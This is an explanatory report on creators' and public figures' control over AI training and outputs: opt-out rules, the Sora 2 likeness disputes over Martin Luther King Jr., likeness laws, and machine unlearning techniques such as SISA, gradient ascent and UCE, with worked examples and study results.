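In May 2024 OpenAI promised a tool called Media Manager, which would let creators identify their works and say whether OpenAI could train on them. This registry of works would have helped artists whose pictures are mostly on other people's websites. OpenAI said the tool would be ready by 2025 but missed that deadline. Its October 2026 announcement of the shared robots.txt entry does not mention Media Manager.

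OpenAI has done more to restrict outputs. Since releasing the image generator DALL-E 3 in 2023, it has instructed its image models to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. The policy also protects artists who never filled in a form, and it goes further than the law requires, because copyright generally protects particular works and not styles.

In March 2025, people used ChatGPT's new image generator to make huge numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI explained that it allowed the styles of studios but not those of individual living artists. Many people, however, associate the Ghibli style with one living artist, the director Hayao Miyazaki. The rule also does not protect artists who died recently, and users can often avoid it by describing a style without naming anyone.

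Company rules on style also do little to stop determined imitators. The British watercolour artist Matty Burnham discovered in 2024 that somebody was making AI versions of his pictures and selling them through fake profiles, according to CNN's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026). Burnham traced the account to Vietnam but does not know who runs it. The imitator could use any image model, including one whose developer has no rule on style. Removing Burnham's pictures from future training data might not help either, because many generators can imitate an uploaded picture. His best remedy is probably to take action against the shops and social networks that host the fake profiles.

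Faces and voices raise different questions, since people usually have no copyright in them.

### Who should have to act first?

The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters because most people never express a preference, and a developer may use their work only under an opt-out system.

Creators argue that silence is not consent. Nobody assumes that a photographer who doesn't answer an email has agreed to an advertising campaign, and many artists do not know that an opt-out exists. An opt-out also puts the work on the person who gains nothing from the use. An illustrator has to keep up with changing formats and search for copies in their spare time, while a developer can pay engineers to check ownership.

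Developers reply that an opt-in is unworkable because a training dataset can include billions of pages, many by people who are anonymous or dead, and it is impossible to ask them all. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper funded by Meta, Biga (2026) adds that countries with restrictive rules will struggle to develop models that understand their own language and culture. Biga considers the EU's opt-out a reasonable compromise, provided that owners can use standard, machine-readable signals. He also points out that copyright still applies to what a model produces, so creators keep some protection whatever the rule on training.

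I think the developers are right that asking permission is difficult for old forum posts, but wrong about large catalogues. Record companies, newspapers and stock photo agencies are easy to find, and several have already sold licences to AI companies. People also cannot normally use something just because its owner is hard to reach, so developers need to argue that learning from a work does its author little harm. That is plausible for a forum post about washing machines, but much less so for Burnham, whose imitators compete with him for buyers.

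The creators' position also has a weakness, because copyright has never required permission for every use. People may quote a book, parody it or learn from it without asking. If training resembles learning, it needs no consent, so a creator's silence is irrelevant. Much therefore depends on whether a model competes with the people whose work it was trained on, which varies by type of work.

Many creators want consent, payment or credit rather than removal. Tim O'Brien, a board member of the Society of Illustrators, asks for meaningful consent, fair compensation and accessible ways to challenge unauthorised use. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for three years of AI training and let each author decide. Some websites now use Really Simple Licensing, which lets publishers state a price or other conditions in a format that crawlers can read. A scientist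 may want a model to learn from their papers so that more people hear of the findings, and may ask only for credit.

Payment works best for owners who can refuse to let their work be used. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's reasoning assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google, when no competition authority has found that they can. Microsoft warns publishers that blocking its AI products from fetching their pages may make them less visible in those products. A small newspaper that depends on visitors may feel it has no real choice. Creative Commons suggests a levy that would support open information in general, without giving individual creators a right to payment. This would avoid billions of tiny negotiations, but an illustrator who has lost commissions to imitators might never receive any of the money.

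Charging for access could also shut out people who can't afford it, and blocks meant for AI crawlers can stop web archives from preserving pages.

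## Who controls the likeness of public figures and of the dead?

Copyright does not usually cover faces and voices, so control over a person's likeness (how they look and sound) depends on other laws, which vary widely by place, and on the rules of the company that runs the image or video generator. The families of several famous people learned how much company rules matter when OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025.

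### Sora's first weeks

Sora 2 turned a written description into a realistic video with sound, and users shared the results in an app. At launch, OpenAI had different rules for living people, fictional characters and the dead.

Living people had the most protection. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists the use of a person's likeness without consent among the model's risks and describes restrictions on uploading videos and realistic photographs of people. People who wanted to appear in Sora videos could record themselves for a feature called cameos and choose who could use their cameo.

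Fictional characters could appear in Sora 2 videos unless their owners objected. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, OpenAI refused opt-outs covering all of a studio's works and expected owners to report individual violations. OpenAI had previously argued against opt-out proposals, saying they were hard to implement.

OpenAI let users depict historical figures without anyone's consent, though the dead could not record a cameo. The Public's Radio's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after disrespectful depictions* reports that within three weeks, people had made videos of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police. Other videos showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech and wrestling Malcolm X. Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz asked why AI developers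 were not acting with the care they would want for their own families. When Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, King's daughter Bernice agreed and made the same request about her own father, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

On October 16, 2025, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that Sora would stop depicting him while the company improved its safeguards for historical figures. Fortune (2025) described this as a pause. Sora could still depict other historical figures unless their representatives asked OpenAI to block it. Videos of John F. Kennedy and Stephen Hawking continued to circulate.

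### Free speech and family control

*OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (Graves, 2025) quotes the joint statement, in which OpenAI recognised "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but believed that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control over how their likeness is used".

These two halves are consistent only if anyone may depict a historical figure until the family objects, after which nobody may. That rule gives free speech very little weight, because anyone with authority over the estate can have depictions blocked just by asking. What users can make then depends on whether the dead person has an organised estate rather than on the video's purpose. The block on depicting King stopped the racist videos, but it would also have stopped a teacher from showing a class how one of his unfilmed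 speeches might have looked. Under the same rule, the heirs of a politician who defended segregation could have him removed from satirical videos about it.

Family control can also affect serious work. When Ava DuVernay directed *Selma*, a 2014 film about King, his estate had already licensed the film rights to his speeches to someone else, so she wrote new speeches that resembled his. The obstacle was copyright, but a family with full control over his likeness could have prevented the film from showing him at all.

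OpenAI could have struck a better balance by letting families veto demeaning videos but not historical or critical ones. That would be difficult because a person or program would have to judge each video. Blocking all depictions of King was a reasonable emergency measure while racist videos were spreading quickly, but it would be a poor permanent rule.

OpenAI was also legally free to choose either policy. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* notes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, restricts the government. OpenAI is a private company, so it could have blocked King's likeness from the first day.

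Critics thought OpenAI should have done that. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* reports complaints from Hollywood agents that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had misled them to gain access to their clients' likenesses. PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating disrespectful Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes* describes a hypothetical family seeing fake footage of the accident that has just killed a relative. An opt-out would not help that family, because they would learn they needed one only by seeing the video.

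### The end of Sora

Sora's rules for living people had gaps too. The actor Bryan Cranston found that users had made videos of him without his consent. He raised this in a joint statement with OpenAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes*. Altman had already announced a switch from opt-out to opt-in. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards again, but *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in a University of Miami law journal, points out that users could still make videos of dead celebrities.

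OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* sets out later rules, under which cameos were called "characters" and people could withdraw permission to use theirs at any time. OpenAI also took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not made a character of themselves. It turned to licensing for fictional characters, and Disney agreed to let fans make videos with many of its characters, starting in early 2026.

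On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The company told Engadget that demand for computing power was growing and that the Sora team would focus on robotics research (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). It did not give the disputes over likeness as a reason. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the planned closing dates as April 26 for the app and website and September 24 for the service that let other companies build on the model. The Disney deal also ended, according to a Hollywood Reporter story cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*.

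Closing Sora did not remove the videos that people had already copied to other sites. According to the headline of Field (2026), *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, civil society groups criticised the lack of redress for people the videos had harmed. The agreement with King's estate covered only OpenAI, so the estate has to ask again if users move to another company's generator.

### Why fame cuts both ways

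Public figures have a weaker case for delisting, but their fame makes misuse of their likeness more likely. Image generators are trained on thousands of pictures of a famous person, viewers recognise the face, and a forged endorsement or confession is worth more to the forger.

If Mara Lind became finance minister, Lind would have a much weaker case for hiding the fraud conviction but would need much more protection from a fake video of Lind announcing that the banks were about to close. These positions are compatible because an accurate report of the conviction helps voters judge Lind, while the fake video makes that harder.

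OpenAI used to block image requests that named a public figure. In March 2025 it began to allow pictures of adult public figures in ChatGPT unless they opted out, but kept its bans on content such as sexual or hateful images. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company did not want to decide who was important enough to protect, so it let anyone the model could depict opt out.

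This opt-out rule is sensible for an actor who earns a living from their appearance. It is more troubling for a head of government, because OpenAI announced no exception for satire, so a president who disliked being mocked could opt out of all AI-generated cartoons. Cartoonists can still draw the president themselves, which limits the loss to public debate, but that loss grows as more people use AI to make their jokes.

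Realistic satire also causes trouble. Somebody turned a profile picture of Zenia Stampe, Denmark's culture minister, into a video in which she appeared to speak. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports her telling the Danish news agency Ritzau that such a video may carry a satire label at the end, but that seeing her own body manipulated still felt like a violation. A label can prevent deception, at least until someone cuts it off, but it doesn't address her complaint. Politicians have always had to put up with unflattering cartoons, but a cartoon does not look like a recording, so it remains an open question whether they should have to put up with these videos too.

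Educational videos are less likely to offend, but they can mislead. A pupil who watches King deliver a speech may later remember invented gestures, or even invented words, as history. Showing which parts come from a transcript would help more than a general notice that the video is AI-generated.

Election deception is a different problem, because its main victims are voters. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the Democratic primary. Biden had not agreed to the calls, but his consent would not have made them less deceptive. A right to control one's own likeness therefore protects elections only when the candidate's interests happen to match the public's, and a candidate could also use the right against critics.

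In 2024, California passed a law aimed directly at election deception after a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement spread online with an imitation of her voice. The parody's maker, Christopher Kohls, sued, and a federal judge soon blocked most of the law because it probably violated the First Amendment.

### Who speaks for the dead?

OpenAI accepted requests from "authorized representatives or estate owners", who are not always the closest relatives. According to press reports in 2015, Robin Williams left the rights to his name and image to a charitable foundation and restricted their use for 25 years after his death. His daughter appealed to people's decency, but the foundation may have had the better claim to file a request with OpenAI. Williams's own instructions are also the best available evidence of what he wanted.

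Relatives can disagree, as King's did in 2014, when the estate, which his two sons controlled, sued Bernice King for his Nobel Peace Prize medal and his Bible. The sons had voted to sell them, and she objected. In 2025 she and the estate both wanted the Sora videos to stop, but a company that assumes relatives always agree will sometimes be wrong.

Under California law, if an actor dies without leaving instructions about their likeness, a surviving husband holds half of the rights and the children share the other half. Using the rights requires the consent of people who hold more than half of them. With two daughters, the husband and one of them can license a digital copy over the other daughter's objection. If both daughters refuse, neither side can act without the other.

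The effect of a deadlock depends on the default. Where the law requires consent, a deadlock prevents the re-creation. Under Sora's opt-out, a deadlock could have let users keep making videos if nobody had authority to object for the estate.

Some relatives want a re-creation that others might oppose. In May 2025, an AI video played in an Arizona court showed Christopher Pelkey, who had died in a road-rage shooting, forgiving the man who killed him. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words. She had not forgiven the killer herself but believed her brother would have. She knew him far better than any judge did and may well have been right. But another relative could have been equally sure that he would have stayed angry, and a video with that message would have looked just as convincing.

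The father who made an avatar of Joaquin Oliver, a victim of the Parkland shooting, had legal authority over his son's likeness. He could therefore license it, but that authority does not establish that his son would have wanted to campaign. Relatives should follow any instructions the dead left. Without instructions, it is reasonable to distinguish a re-creation that one grieving person keeps at home from one that speaks in public. Other relatives can mostly avoid the private one, although private files often get shared.

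### Can the dead be wronged?

Whether King himself has a complaint about the Sora videos, or only his family does, depends on the old philosophical question of whether the dead can be harmed. Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we no longer exist. King could not see the videos, and by Epicurus's reasoning they could not harm him, because he no longer existed in 2025.

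Many philosophers think something can harm a person who never experiences it. In his essay *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel considers someone whose friends secretly betray and ridicule them. Most people think this is bad for the person being betrayed, even if that person never finds out. If they are right, King could have been harmed by the videos even though he never saw them.

The victim is harder to identify. George Pitcher argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the victim is the person as they were when alive. While alive, King presumably wanted people to remember his work with respect, and the videos defeat that wish. Pitcher denied that this requires the present to change the past. If the world ended during the next presidency, he wrote, the current president would already be the second-to-last, although nobody could know it yet. In the same way, an event after a person's death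 can make it true that the hopes they had in life were going to fail. Joel Feinberg defended a similar view in *Harm to Others* (1984).

If every defeated wish harms the person who had it, Pitcher's account awkwardly implies that a woman who hoped her descendants would support a certain football club is worse off when a great-grandson supports a different one. Defenders can limit the account to important interests that concern the person's own life or reputation. That would still cover King, but they need a principled reason for the limit.

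Joan Callahan argued in *On Harming the Dead* (1987) that the dead cannot be harmed, and that people who feel otherwise are responding to other moral concerns, including the claims of the living. Ernest Partridge had given another reason to respect the dead in *Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect* (1981). Living people care about what will happen after they die, so they benefit from a general practice of honouring the wishes of the dead. An actor who knows that nobody will put his face in a pornographic film after his death can live with less worry, even if, as Epicurus held, nothing can harm him once he is dead.

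Partridge's argument is the safest basis for a rule because it works whether or not the dead can be harmed. It gives most weight to what people asked for while alive, so heirs should act more like trustees than owners and should not approve a lucrative advertisement that the dead person would have hated. It offers little support to a family that wants to suppress honest criticism, since the public does not benefit from a practice that prevents people from discussing politicians' records after they die.

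The case for protection also weakens over time if much of it depends on grieving relatives. Legislators seem to agree, because under most likeness laws the protection expires some decades after a person's death.

### What the law protects

The table compares two proposals with the laws of three US states that have been especially active.

| Law | Status | Protection after death | Main exceptions |
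| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark's likeness bill | Introduced in October 2026 | 50 years in the draft | Caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, political and social criticism |
| US NO FAKES Act | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 | Up to 70 years in the 2025 version | News, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody in the 2025 version |
| California | In force | 70 years | News, comment, scholarship, satire, parody, documentary and biographical works |
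| New York | In force | 40 years | News, commentary, satire, parody, documentary and biographical works |
| Tennessee | In force | 10 years, and longer while the likeness stays in commercial use | News, comment, scholarship, satire and parody, as far as the First Amendment protects them |

Denmark's bill would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent. It would protect ordinary people as well as celebrities, and would also protect artists' performances. According to a research note by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), people could use the procedures of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to get illegal imitations taken down. EPRS expected the law to take effect in July 2026, but Stampe introduced the bill on October 8 and now hopes it will take effect in the new year.

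The satire exception would not cover satire that amounted to misinformation and seriously endangered others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The think tank Justitia worried that this could make satirists' position unclear, because Danish law does not clearly define misinformation, and the minister was asked about this in a written question in Folketinget, Denmark's parliament. Stampe accepts that it will be hard to decide which satire loses protection and wants the courts to do it. That is better than leaving the decision to platforms, but a platform has to decide within days whether to remove a video, long before a court can rule.

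The bill would put this protection in Denmark's copyright act, which is an unusual choice. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) critically examines it. The choice matters because people can usually sell a copyright, and few would want a young actor to be able to sell the rights to their face for life.

In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would create a national right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Online platforms would have to remove replicas that the person had not licensed. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that platforms would also have to monitor for these replicas and could be liable for up to $750,000 per work.

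The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill, arguing that it would add another layer of internet censorship and fail to target the real privacy harms of AI replicas (Trendacosta, *Tell Congress*, 2026). The size of the penalty supports the worry about censorship, because a platform that risks $750,000 by leaving up a parody, and very little by deleting it, will delete many parodies that the law allows. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on September 30 (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

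For now, Americans depend mostly on state law. Since 2025, California has allowed estates to claim at least $10,000 from anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film or recording without consent. The law covers only people whose likeness had commercial value, which leaves out most families. New York's law has a similar limit and applies to people who lived in the state when they died. Martin Luther King Jr. lived in Georgia, whose supreme court ruled in 1982 against a company selling plastic busts of him. The court held that his right to control such uses survived his death even though he had never sold his image.

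Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects everyone's voice and likeness. It also applies to companies that supply a tool whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised copies of particular people's voices or likenesses. The developer of a general video generator could probably argue that this provision does not apply, because the tool has many other uses. If that argument succeeded, a court could order the removal of every fake video of King from the internet, but the model that made them could still produce more.

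## What can be removed from a trained model, and who else is affected?

An alternative to filtering a model's answers is to change its weights. This is difficult because no single weight holds the sentence about Mara Lind's conviction, and the weights that contribute to it also help the model write about other things. Researchers have developed methods for removing such material, but most only weaken it. Many also make the model worse at describing or depicting people who made no request.

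### What would count as removal?

The most complete remedy for Lind would be a model that had never read the newspaper's report of the trial. Exact unlearning means changing an existing model so that it could just as well have come from training without the report. Training involves chance, for example in the order in which the program reads the documents, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The definition therefore compares distributions, meaning all the models that a procedure might produce and how likely each one is:

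```
distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F)  =  distribution of Train(D without F)
```

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning by comparison with retraining. The developer alters a finished model to remove the influence of a forget set, such as every copy of the trial report. Unlearning is exact if the distribution of models this produces is the same as the distribution produced by training from scratch on the full data without the forget set. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two distributions, and the developer has to say how to measure it and how large it may be.

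Meeting this standard can involve removing more than a requester expects. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the example of a developer who trained a model on worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission. If the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, the developer has to remove that improvement too. Even when the standard is met, a requester may not get everything they hoped for. If a second newspaper's report of Lind's trial stays in the training data, users can still learn about the conviction from a model that has perfectly unlearned the first report.

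The most reliable way to meet the standard is to delete F and train a new model from scratch. Experts disagree about whether Lind could insist on this. Grasshoff and colleagues cite scholars who argue that the right to erasure covers full retraining, because no other method has a proven guarantee. France's data protection authority says that a company may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. Its position seems more realistic for a request about one fact, especially since retraining would still use any copy of the report that the developer failed to find.

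### Retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues also devised a way to retrain with less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, the system combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. Each document is in only one shard, so removing it affects only one model. The developer also trains each model on its shard in slices, saving a copy of the weights before each slice. To remove a document, the developer retrains from the last copy saved before the model was trained on that document.

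With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight removal requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. For 18 requests on a dataset of house-number photographs, it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, probably because each model learned from too few pictures. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but then the guarantee doesn't cover anything the earlier model learned.

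SISA is of little use to Lind today. A developer has to adopt it before training (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*). The versions for language models mostly cover extra training on top of a finished model, but an old newspaper report is more likely to be in the original training data. Copies of the report would also reduce the savings. If a dozen websites had reprinted it and the developer scattered the pages at random among 20 shards, about nine of the 20 models would need retraining.

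### Training in reverse

Most research on language models therefore starts from the finished weights. Ordinary training makes the text in the training data more likely. A method called gradient ascent does the opposite for the forget set, and researchers usually combine it with a retain set of text that the model should keep. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe a common version. The training program adjusts the weights to make this number, called the loss, as small as possible:

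```
L(θ) = average over F of log p_θ(y | x)  −  λ × average over R of log p_θ(y | x)
```

- θ stands for the model's weights.
- F is the forget set and R is the retain set.
- x is a prompt or the beginning of a text, and y is the text that follows it.
- p_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to y after x.
- log is the natural logarithm, which falls as the probability falls.
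- λ is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that sets how much damage to the retain set counts.

Suppose that each set holds one sentence, and the one in F is "Mara Lind was convicted of fraud". Each time the program halves that sentence's probability, the loss falls by about 0.69, however unlikely the sentence has already become. The program therefore has no natural stopping point, and gradient ascent can ruin a model if it runs for too long. Halving the probability of the sentence in R raises the loss by about 0.69 × λ, which counts against changes that make both sentences less likely.

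The choice of λ is partly a choice between people, because a higher value favours everyone who relies on the rest of the model over whoever wants the material gone. The choice of R matters just as much. If R contains nothing about the dentist who is also called Mara Lind, the formula does nothing specifically to protect that dentist.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how much unlearning some passages affects a model's knowledge of others. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each and unlearned each set separately. After gradient ascent without a retain set, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about passages in the forget set fell from 61.4% to 52.1%. Its accuracy fell from 57.9% to 54.3% on other passages about the same topic, and from 59.0% to 56.2% on unrelated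 topics. The drop on unrelated topics was almost a third of the drop on the forget set, and the model still answered more than half of the questions about the forget set correctly. Two gentler methods did less damage elsewhere but also had much less effect on the forget set.

The damage was fairly predictable. Su and colleagues trained a program to estimate it in advance, mainly from how similar the forget set was to the other text. On a topic the program had not seen, its best version explained about 71% of the variation in the damage that gradient ascent did to Llama. A company could use a check like this to identify requests likely to harm other people before changing the model.

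Removing a model's knowledge of a person can damage closely related knowledge nearly as much. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) reports results on a benchmark about well-known people. After gradient ascent, a Llama 3 model's score on the target fell from 76.9 to 68.4, and its score on closely related knowledge fell from 87.6 to 79.9. Another method, which adds text to the prompt without changing the weights, reduced the target score to 15.0 and the related-knowledge score to 59.9. In Lind's case, the related knowledge might include facts about the victim and the journalist who covered the trial. General tests can miss this damage. After gradient ascent, the same model's reasoning score fell only from 41.0 to 40.4.

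A damaged model may also give wrong answers instead of none. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model before and after it was trained to suppress material about Harry Potter. The altered model was worse at completing sentences about other named people and things, and it sometimes gave them the wrong roles. The effect was mild, but Brian Hood complained about the same kind of error.

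Choosing the right forget set is difficult. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that forget sets often include things the model does not know, and that trying to unlearn these damages other knowledge unnecessarily. A company should therefore test what a model associates with Lind before trying to remove anything. A forget set can also be too narrow. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) tested what happens to 50 similar items when a language model unlearns one. Often the effect on them was small, but in other cases the model lost its basic ability to answer questions about them. Unlearning one newspaper's report could leave what the model learned from a rival newspaper's version almost intact.

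Removal can also harm the person who requested it. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that someone who can question a model before and after unlearning can compare the answers to find out what changed. In some studies, attackers reconstructed the removed data this way. The risk is greatest when a developer has published the weights, because anyone may have kept the older version.

### Editing with a list to erase and a list to keep

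*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, a more direct way to protect neighbours. The method takes one list of things to erase from an image generator and another of things to preserve. Newer methods, such as the one in *Empty SPACE* (2026), build on it.

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. Another program first turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. Tables of weights inside the image model, called matrices, then convert these embeddings into signals about what to draw and where. UCE changes only these matrices, using the same method for each.

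Call the list to erase E and the list to preserve P. The developer also picks a replacement for each erased artist, often just the word "art". UCE then looks for the new matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

```
Σ over E of ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖²   +   Σ over P of ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²
```

Here cᵢ is the embedding of an artist on the erase list, cⱼ is the embedding of an artist on the preservation list, and W_old is the original matrix. The target vᵢ* is the original matrix's output for the replacement, "art". The double bars with a raised 2 mean the squared distance between two outputs. The first sum is small when each erased artist's name has the same effect as "art", and the second is small when each preserved artist's name has the same effect as before.

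The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to W is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and collecting the terms that contain W gives the answer directly:

```
W = (Σ over E of vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ over P of W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) × (Σ over E of cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ over P of cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹
```

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so c cᵀ is a square table of products, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse. The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists point in enough different directions. To guarantee that it exists, Gandikota and colleagues also preserve every coordinate direction of the embedding space, which keeps W from changing more than necessary. The edit takes less than a minute because it requires no training.

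### Three painters in two dimensions

An invented model with two numbers per embedding shows how an edit affects similar artists. The first number is the strength of an artist's watercolour washes, and the second is the hardness of the outlines, with negative numbers for soft edges. Ada paints pure washes, so her embedding is (1, 0). Ben combines washes with hard outlines (0.8, 0.6), and Cleo combines them with soft edges (0.8, −0.6). The replacement, "art", has no distinctive style, so its embedding is (0, 0). W_old leaves every embedding unchanged, and the coordinate directions have a weight of 0.1.

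Ada asks for erasure, and nobody is on the preservation list. The formula gives:

```
W = | 0.09   0 |
    | 0      1 |
```

This matrix shrinks the first number to about a tenth for everyone. Ada's style almost disappears, but so do the washes in Ben's and Cleo's. If the developer puts Ben on the preservation list, the result is:

```
W = | 0.19   0.84 |
    | 0      1    |
```

The new entry, 0.84, adds washes back wherever there are hard outlines, which distinguish Ben from Ada.

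| Artist | Original | Ada erased, nobody preserved | Ada erased, Ben preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | (0.19, 0) |
| Ben | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.07, 0.6) | (0.66, 0.6) |
| Cleo | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.07, −0.6) | (−0.35, −0.6) |

Ben gets most of his washes back, and Ada's erasure becomes slightly weaker. Cleo is on neither list, but the model now reproduces her style less accurately than before, because the correction that restores washes to hard outlines also removes them from soft ones.

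Using only two dimensions exaggerates Cleo's problem, because real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which give the formula more ways to distinguish artists. In Gandikota and colleagues' experiments, a longer preservation list also helped artists who were on neither list. When the researchers erased ten artists, those on neither list hardly changed as long as the preservation list had at least 500 artists. Protecting them therefore seems possible, but someone first has to compile a long list.

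### Similar styles in real image models

UCE also worked well on objects. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds one at a time, including golf balls, churches and French horns, without a preservation list. On average, a classifier's accuracy on pictures of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while its accuracy on the other nine stayed about the same. But objects as different as golf balls and French horns make this an easy test of whether erasing one concept damages similar ones.

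In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), Amara, Humayun and colleagues set a harder test. They erased 15 artists from the image generator Stable Diffusion, then asked it for images in the style of similar artists, such as Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh. The table shows how often, in per cent, a classifier recognised the requested artist. A successful edit would give low numbers in the first two columns and leave the last unchanged.

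| Method | Erased artist, by name | Erased artist, paraphrased | Similar artists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 72.3 | 80.7 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 21.1 | 52.2 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 20.2 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| ESD | 15.1 | 61.9 | 40.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5 | 37.4 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Receler removed an artist's style most thoroughly when the prompt named the artist, but the classifier then recognised similar artists only a third as often as before. UCE did the least harm to similar artists, but paraphrased prompts still produced the erased artist's style about half the time. Amara and colleagues conclude that these methods are not ready for real use. They tested an old version of Stable Diffusion, and their classifier recognised only 69% to 81% of the artists even before any edit, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

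Erasing a concept can also affect related concepts and miss examples of the concept itself. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "red car" affected pictures of red buses, and erasing "car" left the model still able to draw a red car. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) notes that many methods encourage preservation through a penalty but do not enforce it. UCE's second sum is such a penalty, which is why Ben lost some of his washes even though he was on the preservation list.

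### Has the information gone?

A model that scores low on test questions after unlearning may have lost the information, or may only have stopped giving it in reply to those questions. Ren and colleagues review growing evidence that gradient ascent and its variants, which were designed to remove knowledge, often only suppress it. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that two methods that seemed to work on direct questions still leaked a great deal on indirect ones. People can often recover knowledge that a model seems to have lost, sometimes just by rewording a question. Changes that a developer later makes to the model for ordinary reasons can also bring the knowledge back.

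Even real removal does not guarantee that an output will never appear. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes every document containing a particular phone number and retrains. The new model has still learned how phone numbers look and may produce that one by chance. More worryingly, a model given someone's age and address may correctly guess their illness from what it learned about similar people, although it never saw their records. Deleting more data makes such guesses less likely, but it also removes information about people who did not ask for removal.

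Someone also has to decide what to delete. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove a person's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures where the person is only in the background. The other people in the pictures may want them kept.

Yoon and colleagues go further and argue that much of what researchers call unlearning is policy on how a model should behave. In their example, a model asked to "forget Stephen King" might have to stop giving facts about his life, stop quoting his novels or stop discussing the films based on them, and the training data doesn't determine which. Similarly, a request to forget Lind's conviction leaves open whether the model may describe the fraud without naming Lind. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely defined set of data, with a retrained model as the standard of comparison.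 Many benchmarks, including the one with well-known people, have no such model, so they measure suppression.

Yoon and colleagues accept that researchers could keep the broad term if they said clearly which guarantee they meant. The wording matters to people who have to rely on a company's promise. In Houghton (2026), *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, the musicians' advocate Chris Castle warns that a contract to leave songs out of future training does not prove that they have been removed from an existing model. Houghton advises musicians never to give up consent or payment in return for a promise of deletion later.

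*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems also keep information outside the model, in search indexes, temporary copies and the saved memories of AI agents. An agent that had noted Lind's conviction while screening tenants could use the note again after the company had changed the model, and a test of the model alone would not detect the note.

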